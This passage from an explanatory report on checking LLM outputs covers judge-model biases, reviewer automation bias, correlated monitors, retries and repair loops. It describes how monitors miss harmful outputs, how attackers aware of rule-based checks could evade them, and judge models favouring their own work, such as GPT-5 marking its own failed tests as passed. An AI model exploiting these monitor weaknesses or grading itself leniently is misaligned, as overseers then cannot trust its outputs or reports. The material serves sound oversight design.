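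Current judges don't reward every kind of length, however. The 2026 models in Lukassen and colleagues' test penalised padding, even when it was added to the better answer. Formatting can matter more than length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and similar formatting. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

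Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

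Both terms concern the same answer, so good writing doesn't by itself increase the difference between them. On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures slightly overstate the bias, because every judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. If all eight did so equally, the real shift would be about 1.07 places.

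Hiding the models' names does not prevent this. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the average gap fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Using another model from the same family as the judge may not help either, since models ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from outside the family did.

The gap does not prove that the judges were wrong. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, and a model might rank its own answer higher because that answer is correct and the others are wrong. *PRIMEAPE* provides better evidence because it uses human labels, and it also found self-preference for most pairs of judges and related models.

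*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference was close to zero when style was removed from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so none of the wording was their own, and then scored one another's selections. The result adjusts for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and leaves out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Familiar wording or reasoning is therefore a likely cause of self-preference in ordinary text.

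However, Chae and colleagues also found that judges scored a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. This seems to conflict with the small effect of names in Ansari and colleagues' study, but a model may connect the word "your" with itself more readily than a product name. A judge's prompt should not say who wrote the text, and the bank should choose a judge from a different model family than its chatbot.

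Superficial features of a text can also sway some judges, and Gupta and Joshi note that larger models are not reliably safer.

### How often a single judge is wrong

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes error rates for several verifiers of mathematical answers.

| Verifier | Test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Rule-based matcher | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
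| AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised model | Labelled answers, with the wrong ones made by altering right ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The first two rows show why a language model should not replace a rule that already works. On the same problems, the matcher made fewer errors of both kinds than the language model. But the matcher needs a reference answer in a form it can compare, and there isn't one for a reply about a fund.

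The specialised model's figures come from a different test, so they are not directly comparable with the others. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which first reported these figures, used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. Such errors may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes. In the same test, another specialised model accepted 21.6% of the altered answers and rejected 32.4% of the correct ones, so specialised training does not guarantee a low miss rate.

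If the rates did carry over to 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, the general language model would let through about 67 wrong answers and block 130 right ones. AceMath would let through four wrong answers and block 314 right ones. For each additional wrong answer it caught, AceMath would block about three more right ones. That would be worthwhile if a wrong answer could hurt someone, but not if a user can easily check the result.

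Judges that apply rubrics also make both kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge whose rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection were 10.3% and 6.8% on medical rubrics, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics. These rates were measured against a panel of leading models, so the real rates could differ. Error rates can also depend on how hard the problems are. A verifier without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. An error rate measured on easy cases would therefore be misleading for a service that handles difficult questions.

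### Refining a judge

Judges generally do better with narrow questions. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, a consultancy paper for banks and insurers, Breeden (2025) advises staff to list the statements that must be true of an acceptable message and have the judge check each one, instead of asking it whether the message is "ethical". Breeden argues that this prevents the judge from sharing the biases of the model it supervises.

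*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found self-preference even on criteria that software could verify, such as whether a text contains no commas, though it was weaker than when judges compared two outputs. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so this ratio compares two small error rates. The cause may also be that a model that overlooks a bug while writing a program may overlook it again while judging. A judge from another model family is still worth having, even when every question is narrow.

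A reference answer gives the judge something to compare the output with. The evidence that this helps is partly indirect. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained on rubrics written using reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them.

Requiring evidence also helps, if software confirms that the evidence exists. In the legal citation test described earlier, all the models caught more errors when told to check the quotation and the page.

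Soumik measured how several changes to a model judge affected its agreement with people on 400 comparisons. The most effective was a combination in which the judge scored five criteria, reasoned step by step and saw each pair in both orders, with a tie recorded if the two verdicts differed. Agreement rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, to 69.5%, and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 71.0%. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. The combination doubles the number of calls, but even with it, Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fifteenth as much per comparison as Claude Sonnet 4.

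More consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "equal" and had them analyze each summary in writing before comparing the summaries on separate criteria. Together, the changes reduced disagreement between verdicts when the order of the summaries was swapped by 44% to 65%. But the judges answered "equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent, so developers should also track how often the judge picks a winner.

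A newer kind of judge returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues call these typed decision models and found that the 2026 language models typically cost 37 times as much. All eight that they tested had an order bias, but averaging the probabilities from both orders removes it. In most tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A system could therefore send low-probability verdicts to a person.

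Even confident verdicts can be unreliable, though. When Lukassen and colleagues used emotionally worded versions of the better answer, the typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and even confident verdicts changed. Some of that drop may be justified, because the rewording may also have made the answers less clear.

The developer should test any judge on labelled cases and count misses and false blocks separately. *Noise-corrected GRPO* did this with about 747 right and 747 wrong answers. With that many cases, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point for a rate of 2.0% and 3.5 points for a rate of 39.2%. The wrong answers should come from the model whose outputs the judge will check.

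### People who defer to the machine

Many systems send doubtful outputs to a person, who usually sees what the automatic check decided. This can lead to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by confirming a decision to block an acceptable output. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the check did not flag it.

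Wrong AI suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even for very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

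Two studies from 2026 report much lower figures, partly because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. But the 560 include the cases where the advice was right, in which automation bias can't cause errors.

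*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI assistance in which adopting a wrong prediction caused harm in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in 120 of those readings, so harm occurred in 10% of the cases where it could have. Operators should ask for the harm rate among wrong predictions, because it shows how well reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

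How strongly people defer to AI depends on who they are and what they are doing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks. The effect was much weaker among experts doing tasks like their real work, though experts can still show it, as the radiologists did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

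People defer to other people as well as to machines. In a study described in *Source-Dependent Deference*, all the advice came from humans, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label. Telling reviewers that a verdict came from a colleague would therefore not make them more critical.

Fabricated references can pass professional review as well. In 2025 an Australian government department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that cited nonexistent works. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare it. An academic noticed the false references after publication, and the firm repaid part of its fee.

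### Rare faults and the size of the queue

Reviewers also miss faults because faults are rare. Breeden attributes this to the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection as a monotonous task goes on, and the prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when targets are uncommon. Researchers have observed the prevalence effect in airport security screeners and in inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. Someone who has seen hundreds of good items in a row tends to stop searching sooner and to need stronger evidence before calling an item bad.

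In the running example, this is a much bigger problem for outputs that pass the check than for outputs it blocks. About one in three blocked outputs is bad, compared with one in 3,900 passed outputs. A person who read 1,000 passed outputs a day would see a bad one about every four days.

The check blocks 14,700 outputs a day. Reviewing them at one minute each takes 245 hours, so if a reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, the service needs about 41 reviewers on duty every day. Reading all 985,300 outputs that pass would take about 16,400 hours a day. A reply that the reviewer has to compare with a prospectus would probably take more than a minute.

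Even a fully staffed review can increase residual risk. Suppose the reviewers release 95% of the good outputs in the queue and mistakenly release 5% of the bad ones. False blocks fall from 9,950 to about 500 a day, but misses rise from 250 to about 490. The service would avoid about 40 false blocks for each extra miss. That may be worthwhile for ordinary chat, but the operator should make the choice deliberately.

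Reviewing only the blocks that users contest would reduce the work. If users contested 10% of them, reviewing those would take 24.5 hours of work a day. This approach suits a chatbot whose users can see that something is missing, but not a system that sends its output straight to another program.

### Designing the reviewer's task

Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's can reduce deference. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, but the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still sometimes abandoned correct ones. The system should keep the first judgement and send disagreements to a second person, so that a reviewer can't resolve them simply by adopting the machine's answer.

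According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on a machine's output, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a reviewer who sees the disputed fee beside a highlighted sentence from the prospectus can confirm the error in seconds. A fluent paragraph on why the reply seems misleading may only make a wrong verdict more convincing.

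When faults are rare, an operator can plant known errors among the outputs under review, as airports project images of fake weapons onto scans of real luggage. Adding 50 known errors to a daily sample of 1,000 passed outputs would make about one item in 21 bad, which should counter the prevalence effect. The operator could also estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If they overlooked 50 of the 250 errors planted over five days, their miss rate would be about 20%, give or take 5 points. The planted errors should be copies of real past failures, because reviewers may learn to recognise artificial ones, and the software must keep them from reaching users. Shorter shifts and varied work should help with the vigilance decrement.

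Reviewers also need the authority to stop the system. Breeden warns that managers are reluctant to switch off a faulty system when they have nothing to replace it with, and recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a shutdown and keeping a fallback ready. The bank might decide that if reviewers confirm three wrong fees in an hour, the person on duty switches the chatbot to fixed answers without asking a manager. The fallback has to work at that moment, so if it depends on human agents, the bank must already have trained them.

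## Combining checks and retrying rejected outputs

Every kind of check misses some bad outputs, so developers often run several and block an output if any of them flags it. Suppose the service in the running example adds a second check that also misses 5% of bad outputs. If the two checks err independently, only 0.25% of bad outputs (5% of 5%) get past both, and the day's misses fall from 250 to about 13.

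Errors are rarely independent, though. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, φ, which is 0 if the errors coincide only as often as chance would produce and 1 if the two checks err on exactly the same outputs. For two checks with the same miss rate m:

share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 5% and φ = 0.4, the result is 2.15%, or about 108 misses a day. The second check still removes more than half of the misses, but a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the remaining misses by a factor of almost nine.

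Two checks developed independently can still miss the same bad outputs, because some are harder to catch than others. Suppose each check misses half of the hardest tenth of bad outputs and catches the rest, so that each misses 5% overall. Even if their errors within the hardest tenth are independent, a quarter of that tenth will pass both checks, which is 2.5% of all bad outputs.

False blocks add up when any single check can block an output. The table assumes that each check blocks 1% of good outputs and that φ is the same for both kinds of error.

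| | Misses a day | False blocks a day |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 250 | 9,950 |
| Either of two can block, independent errors | about 13 | about 19,800 |
| Either of two can block, φ = 0.4 | about 108 | about 15,900 |
| Both must flag the output, φ = 0.4 | about 393 | about 4,000 |

With ten such checks and independent errors, the service would block about 95,000 good outputs a day. Blocking an output only when both checks reject it is much like raising a threshold: fewer good outputs are blocked, but more bad ones get through.

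### Nine judges and about two votes

Some developers take a majority vote from a panel of judge models, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

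Kohli then calculated φ for the errors of every pair of judges and converted the average into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges. The average φ was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The average of the nine votes was about as noisy as the average of 2.18 independent ones. Adding judges hardly helps, because the number of effective votes can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. Five judges already gave 1.96, and a hundred with the same correlation would give about 2.5.

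The panel chose the correct label 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% on this collection, and on two similar collections it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's score only to 72.2%.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A system that treats a unanimous verdict as almost certainly correct would therefore accept far more errors than its designers expect.

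The correlation was only slightly lower between judges from different companies (0.39) than between judges from the same company (about 0.44). The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering slightly reduced the number of effective votes, to 1.94.

Some of the shared errors may not be real errors, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and the most common label sometimes had only a narrow lead. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses.

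A panel can still be useful to a developer who has no labelled cases. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel beat a judge chosen at random by 4.5 points. A developer who has labelled cases can use them to find the best judge, and may do better with that judge alone.

### Different designs and different information

A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. In September 2026 they compared the first, Jev, with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 verdicts that people had also given. They added the second, Perplexity's Decider, in October.

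The three language models also judged the cases behind Jev's 84 most confident wrong verdicts. Of their 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so, based on how often each language model gave that answer in comparable cases. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

These shared errors limit the value of a cascade, in which a cheap model judges every output and passes the ones it is unsure about to a more expensive model. A cascade improves on the expensive model only where the cheap one is confident and right and the expensive one is wrong. With the three language models as the second stage, the best cascade beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the thresholds. But cascades often matched the best language model at less than half the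 cost, which is a good reason to put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive model.

Where several people had rated the output, they also disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that were missing from the criteria given to the judges. If so, another judge given the same criteria would make the same mistakes, whatever its design, and the remedy would be to add those conventions to the criteria.

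Rules written by people and judge models miss far fewer of the same cases than two judge models do. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 text patterns and four language models on actions that AI agents might take, such as running a command. A check should have blocked 560 of these actions. The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 1.4%, and they actually both missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should both have missed about 1.1% on the same assumption, but they both missed 5.2%.

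Yang also calculated how many independent layers each pair was worth:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the two miss rates)

A pair with independent errors scores 2, and a pair whose errors coincide scores about 1. The table counts an action as missed if the check sent it to a person instead of blocking it.

| Pair | Median φ | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judge models | 0.43 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
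| Rules and one judge model | 0.014 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

Yang did not establish that the rules and judges err independently. The planned statistical test was inconclusive, partly because the rules and judges missed so few of the same cases. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, where every layer missed most cases, the misses of the rule–judge pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Yang also did not test the checks against attackers who adapted to them, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

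We cannot tell from a check's accuracy on its own how much it will add to other checks. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, their miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed. The original rules caught 17 to 28 actions that a panel had missed, depending on which judges were on it, whereas a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

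The bank should therefore choose a second check that uses different information from the first. If its judge model compares replies with an extract from a prospectus, and the extract leaves out a fee, a second judge with the same extract will also miss an error in that fee. A program that looks up the fee in the fund database would catch it. The bank can compare candidate checks by collecting bad replies that its current checks missed and counting how many each candidate catches. It should also count the good replies that each candidate blocks but the current checks let through.

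### Retrying until an answer passes

When a check blocks an output, many systems ask the model for another. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that the check accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system keeps trying until the check accepts something:

share of accepted answers that are right = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

On a hard task with p = 0.2, a check with τ = 0.95 and f = 0.10 accepts a right answer on 19% of attempts and a wrong answer on 8%. About 30% of the accepted answers (8/27) are therefore wrong, even though the check rejects nine out of ten wrong answers.

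Iyengar proves that if the system submits a random accepted answer, its chance of being right cannot exceed this share, however many attempts it makes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the average number of attempts per accepted answer as 1 / (τp + f(1 − p)), which is 3.7 in this example.

Retrying also raises the number of wrong answers that reach users.

| Maximum attempts | Right answer delivered | Wrong answer delivered | Nothing delivered |
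|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 8% | 73% |
| 3 | 43% | 18% | 39% |
| 5 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 67% | 28% | 4% |

Allowing ten attempts raises the share of requests that end in a wrong answer from 8% to 28%, even though the service looks much better because it almost always returns something. An operator who calculated residual risk from the check's 10% miss rate on single attempts would overlook most of this increase.

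Adding a second check can make accepted answers more accurate than one check allows. If both checks must accept an answer and their errors are independent, about 4% of accepted answers are wrong. If their errors are correlated, with φ = 0.4 for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, about 17% are wrong. Zhao and colleagues' formula for several checks assumes independence, so it would give too optimistic a result for two similar judges, which tend to make the same errors.

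### Capping and counting attempts

In practice, some questions are harder than others, and a question that needed many attempts is probably a hard one. Suppose the model answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. With the same check as before, the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on which attempt the check first accepted.

| Attempt on which the check accepted | Share of these answers that are wrong |
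|---|---|
| First | 11% |
| Second | 40% |
| Third | 72% |
| Fourth | 82% |
| Fifth | 83% |

Almost all the easy questions have an accepted answer within two attempts, so later attempts mostly give the check more chances to accept a wrong answer to a hard question. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, this system should stop after the second attempt and use its fallback.

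Rao, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in answers to mathematics problems (*Mining or Synthesis?*, 2026). They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce at least one answer that an automatic verifier accepted and at least one that it rejected. Human experts reviewed a sample of the accepted answers and judged 28% to be wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight.

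The grouping doesn't measure only the effect of retrying, because a problem also had to produce a rejected answer. But the trend matches what the formula predicts. Two language models also reviewed the answers, and their estimates for the group with five to eight attempts were only 13% and 24%. A developer who audited the retries with a judge model would therefore see the rise but greatly underestimate it.

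The system should store the number of attempts with every accepted output. The operator can then send outputs that took several attempts to a person for review, and measure the share of wrong answers for each number of attempts. The system should also report how many requests reached the limit on attempts, since these would otherwise look like ordinary refusals.

The number of attempts also affects how strict a check should be. In Iyengar's study, a language model scored a software agent's patches. With only one attempt per issue, rejecting every patch with a score below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again when the model rejected a correct patch. Iyengar's planning method used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two and a stricter one for four or more. A wrong patch and no patch lower the share of issues resolved equally,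 so a team that would rather have no patch than a wrong one should keep the check even for a single attempt.

Tasks with many dependent steps raise the question of how far back to go after a failure. Zhao and colleagues consider an agent that checks its work every k steps and returns to the last accepted point if the check fails. For a task of n steps, an error rate of ε per step and a perfect check that costs c model calls:

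expected cost = (n / k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

If a task has 16 steps, each with a 4.9% chance of error, and each check takes one model call, checking after every step takes about 34 calls in total. Checking only at the end takes about 38, because one error spoils the whole run, and checking every four steps takes 24.4. When Zhao and colleagues tried the four-step interval with GPT-6 Astra on arithmetic tasks, they measured 24.2 calls. Their checker was a program that could compute the correct result. A judge model would miss some errors, which would then spoil later steps.

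### When more votes lower precision

Developers may also try to improve a check by asking it, or several similar judges, about the same answer many times and taking the majority verdict. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that a single vote accepts a right and a wrong answer, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the chances that a majority of k votes does so. Iyengar proves that, when the number of attempts is unlimited, k votes lower the share of accepted answers that are right exactly when:

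Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Adding votes does harm when it increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. This can happen because a majority vote turns a moderate tendency to accept an answer into near-certain acceptance.

In an example from Iyengar, replacing a single vote with the majority of a very large number of votes lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 56% to 50%. In the example, 40% of the answers are right. The judges always accept 90% of the right answers and always reject the other 10%, so extra votes don't affect the results for right answers. Each vote has a 75% chance of accepting a wrong answer from a group that makes up 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting any other wrong answer. A single vote therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while the majority accepts 60%, because it accepts every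 answer in the first group and none of the others.

Real judges met the condition on one benchmark but not on another. Iyengar drew each vote from a pool of eight judge models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, increasing the number of votes from one to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers. Precision fell because the relative increase was larger for wrong answers (5.2%) than for right ones (2.6%). A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and more votes from the same pool could not correct those errors.

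On MATH-500, the extra votes mainly wasted money, changing the share of problems the whole system got right by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions the system got right by up to 4.8 points. Developers should therefore measure both ratios on labelled answers before paying for more votes.

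### Repairs that damage good outputs

A system can have a model repair a rejected output instead of generating a new one. Repair keeps what was good in the output, but it can also introduce new errors. In the running example, 68% of blocked outputs are good, so most repairs would start with an output that didn't need repair.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe repair with two probabilities. A repair fixes a wrong output with chance α and damages a right one with chance β. If b is the system's current belief that the output is right, one more repair changes the chance of a right output by:

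expected gain = (1 − b)α − bβ

The gain is zero when b = α / (α + β). The paper's method, VRR-Stop, keeps repairing while its belief b is below this boundary and otherwise delivers the current version. In an ordinary test on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, α was 0.423 and β was 0.020, so repair was worthwhile until b reached about 95%. In a stress test on the same benchmark, α was 0.320 and β was 0.786, and the boundary fell to 29%.

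VRR-Stop estimates b, the probability that the current answer is right, by asking the verifier about each version eight times and applying Bayes' rule. In the stress test, 70% of first answers were right, and the verifier accepted right answers 82.3% of the time and wrong ones 36.4% of the time. At these rates, if the verifier accepts a first answer five times out of eight, b is about 75% and the system should stop. If it accepts the answer four times, b is about 27% and the system should repair the answer. The calculation assumes that the eight verdicts are independent, but verdicts from repeated calls to one model may not be.

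Wu and colleagues made the stress test deliberately harsh by giving the repairing model a corrupted copy of each problem, while the verifier got the original. In one case, the first answer, $75, was correct, but the verifier accepted it only four times out of eight. The repairer's copy had "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes", so the repairer changed the answer to $40, which the verifier accepted six times.

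| Method on 500 GSM8K problems, stress test | Right at the end | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when most verdicts accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop scored 60.6 points higher than a method that makes five repairs to every answer, regardless of the verifier's verdicts. A fairer comparison is with stopping when most verdicts accept the answer, which VRR-Stop beat by 3.2 points. Its 2.2-point lead over making no repairs could be due to chance, and its main benefit was avoiding the damage that repairs can do.

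The results also show that α and β change between repairs, although they are constant in the model. With the measured values, repeated repair should have left about 29% of answers right, but the share fell to 11.6%, so later repairs must have been even more harmful than the first. Wu and colleagues estimated the two probabilities from up to 300 labelled pairs of outputs from before and after a repair. A developer would have to collect new pairs after changing the repairing model.

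A more accurate verifier does not make the repairer less likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. On MATH-500, the verifier accepted about 11% of wrong answers and rejected about 12% of right ones, yet a fixed five rounds of repair still cut the share of right answers from 79.8% to 15.0%. With VRR-Stop, the share stayed at 79.8%.

### Keeping the best earlier version

VRR-Stop fails when the verifier can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a stress test with Llama-3-8B, the verifier accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. The method estimated that the verifier rejected only 7.7% of right answers, but the real figure was 60.9%, so it treated rejections as strong evidence of an error and tried to repair many right answers. The share of right answers fell from 80.3% to 22.3%.

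For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose VRR-Guard, which needs no estimates of error rates. It keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a new version receives at least five more acceptances out of eight. At the end, it delivers the version it kept, which may be the first.

| GSM8K test | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Qwen2.5-3B | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
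| Stress, Qwen2.5-3B | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Stress, Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the ordinary test, where repair helped, VRR-Guard missed about half of the possible gain. In the stress tests, it performed about as well as no repair or slightly better. Its advantage may be somewhat smaller on new tasks, because Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five votes after trying several values on the same saved runs. The models were also small and several generations old, so a current model might damage far fewer answers.

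A developer can find out by running the repair step on a few hundred labelled outputs, including some that are already right. Repairing only the wrong ones would measure α but leave β unknown. If repair fixes 40% of the wrong outputs and damages 8% of the right ones, the boundary is 0.40 / 0.48, or about 83%. Until the developer has measured both rates, the system should save every version and require clear evidence before replacing an earlier one. Evidence from a test or a database lookup is stronger than evidence from the model that made the repair.

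## Measuring a check and setting its threshold

To choose between checks, retries and repairs, an operator needs to know how often each one errs, and measuring that requires outputs that people have labelled good or bad. The operator runs the check on these outputs and counts the bad ones it passes (misses) and the good ones it blocks (false blocks). The miss rate is calculated from the bad outputs alone and the false-block rate from the good ones alone, so the operator can add extra bad outputs to the test without distorting either rate. But the bad outputs can't all come from the log of what the check blocked, because that log contains no misses.

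A test with few bad outputs leaves a lot of doubt about a check's miss rate. Suppose the check catches all n bad outputs in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test with 300 bad outputs and no misses is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 1%. The table gives the highest miss rate compatible with other results, using a standard method, the Clopper–Pearson bound.

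| Misses found | Among 100 bad outputs | Among 300 | Among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Errors in the evaluation code can make a check's measured error rates wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) examined DonkeyRail, a classifier that looks for hidden instructions copied into an AI agent's replies. DonkeyRail's public code estimated error rates by interpolating between points on a curve instead of applying the threshold and counting the errors. As a result, all 21 published configurations had at least one wrong rate. For one of them, the code reported a false-block rate of 50.0%, but the classifier had flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%.

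### Finding misses among the passed outputs

In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 passed outputs would contain 0.25 misses on average, and more than three-quarters of samples would contain none. A sample with no misses shows only that at most about 0.3% of passed outputs are bad. That limit works out to almost 3,000 misses a day, while the real number is 250.

Operators can find more misses for the same effort by labelling more of the outputs that the check was unsure about. Suppose 20,000 of the passed outputs scored just below the threshold, and these contain 200 of the 250 misses. The operator labels 1,000 outputs from this group and 1,000 from the rest, then weights each labelled output by the number of outputs it represents, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection.

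| Passed outputs | Number | Labelled | Weight | Misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| All others | 965,300 | 1,000 | 965.3 | 0.05 |

Ten misses in 2,000 labels would suggest about 4,900 misses a day without the weights, but 200 with them. The weighted estimate is right on average but varies widely from sample to sample. About 95% of the time, the operator finds no miss in the larger group and estimates roughly 200 misses a day. Otherwise, each miss found there adds 965 to the estimate.

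To turn this into a miss rate, the operator also needs the bad outputs that the check blocked. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, give the formula they use at Pinterest, where a model passes some doubtful posts automatically and sends the others to human reviewers:

miss rate = weighted bad items among those passed / weighted bad items among all those labelled

If reviewers label all 4,750 bad outputs that the check blocks, each has a weight of 1, and the estimate is usually 200 / 4,950, or about 4%. One miss in the larger group would raise it to about 20%. Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights, which reduces these jumps but can bias the estimate. The system must also record each item's chance of selection when it draws the sample.

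*Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) uses weighted sampling to set thresholds for database searches, and gives every record a minimum chance of selection rather than sampling only the uncertain ones. If a check gave low scores to one whole kind of bad output, such as dangerous advice in Hindi, a sample chosen by score alone would never include it, and the check would look excellent despite missing it.

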